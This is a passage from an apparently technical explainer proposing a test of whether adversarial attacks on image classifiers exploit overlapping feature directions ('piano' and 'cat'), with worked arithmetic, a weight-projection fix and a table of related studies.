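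If the "piano" and "cat" directions overlap, any move towards "cat" also raises the readout along "piano", so a higher readout wouldn't confirm the prediction. The researchers therefore have to measure how much the neurons that normally respond to pianos add to the layer. This requires neurons, or dictionary entries, that they can interpret with some confidence.

The last step is to remove the suspected cause. Suppose the attack has increased the piano neurons' contribution by 2 units along $v_A$, that $q_A$ is 0.3, and that "cat" leads "dog" by 0.4. If the scores are a linear readout of this layer, restoring those neurons to their original activations should reduce the lead by 0.6 and bring back "dog". Restoring neurons for an unrelated concept with no overlap should do neither.

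A more general intervention changes the network instead of one run. If $v_A$ has length 1, replacing $w_t$ with

$$w_t - (w_t \cdot v_A)\,v_A,$$

and doing the same for $w_s$, stops the piano feature from affecting either score. There is a side effect. If the "cat" readout matches the direction of the cat feature and overlaps with "piano" by 0.3, the cat feature's own effect on its score falls from 1 to 0.91, so the researchers should check that the network still recognises real cats. They should then run the attacks again. If the old perturbations fail but new ones are just as small, the overlap was only one of many equally easy routes.

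Published studies cover parts of this test, mostly in other settings.

| Step | Closest published work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Collect many near-minimal sets | *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* checked every single pixel in MNIST pictures; Ignatiev and colleagues collected 100 small change sets per picture for decision trees | Large photograph classifiers |
| Compare with random successes | The replication of the toy experiments used successful random directions; Modas and colleagues measured how often random changes fool a network | The internal effects of random successes in image classifiers |
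| Predict the effect of an overlap | Stevinson and colleagues did so for dense attacks; Gandelsman and colleagues predicted CLIP's errors from its neurons | Sparse attacks on pixels |
| Check inside the network | Stevinson and colleagues compared shifts at the last layer; Rathi and Yu patched individual filters | Separating unrelated concepts from direct evidence |
| Remove the overlap and attack again | Stevinson and colleagues removed overlaps in toy networks and attacked again | Removing one chosen overlap from a trained image classifier |

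The largest gap in the evidence is the removal step. Xu and colleagues made a ResNet more resistant by switching off ten filters, but they chose those filters for their sensitivity to the attack rather than for any overlap between concepts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* states that there is no method for controlling superposition in real networks. That may be true of the total amount, but the test only requires removing one overlap at a time, and the class weights at the last layer can be edited.
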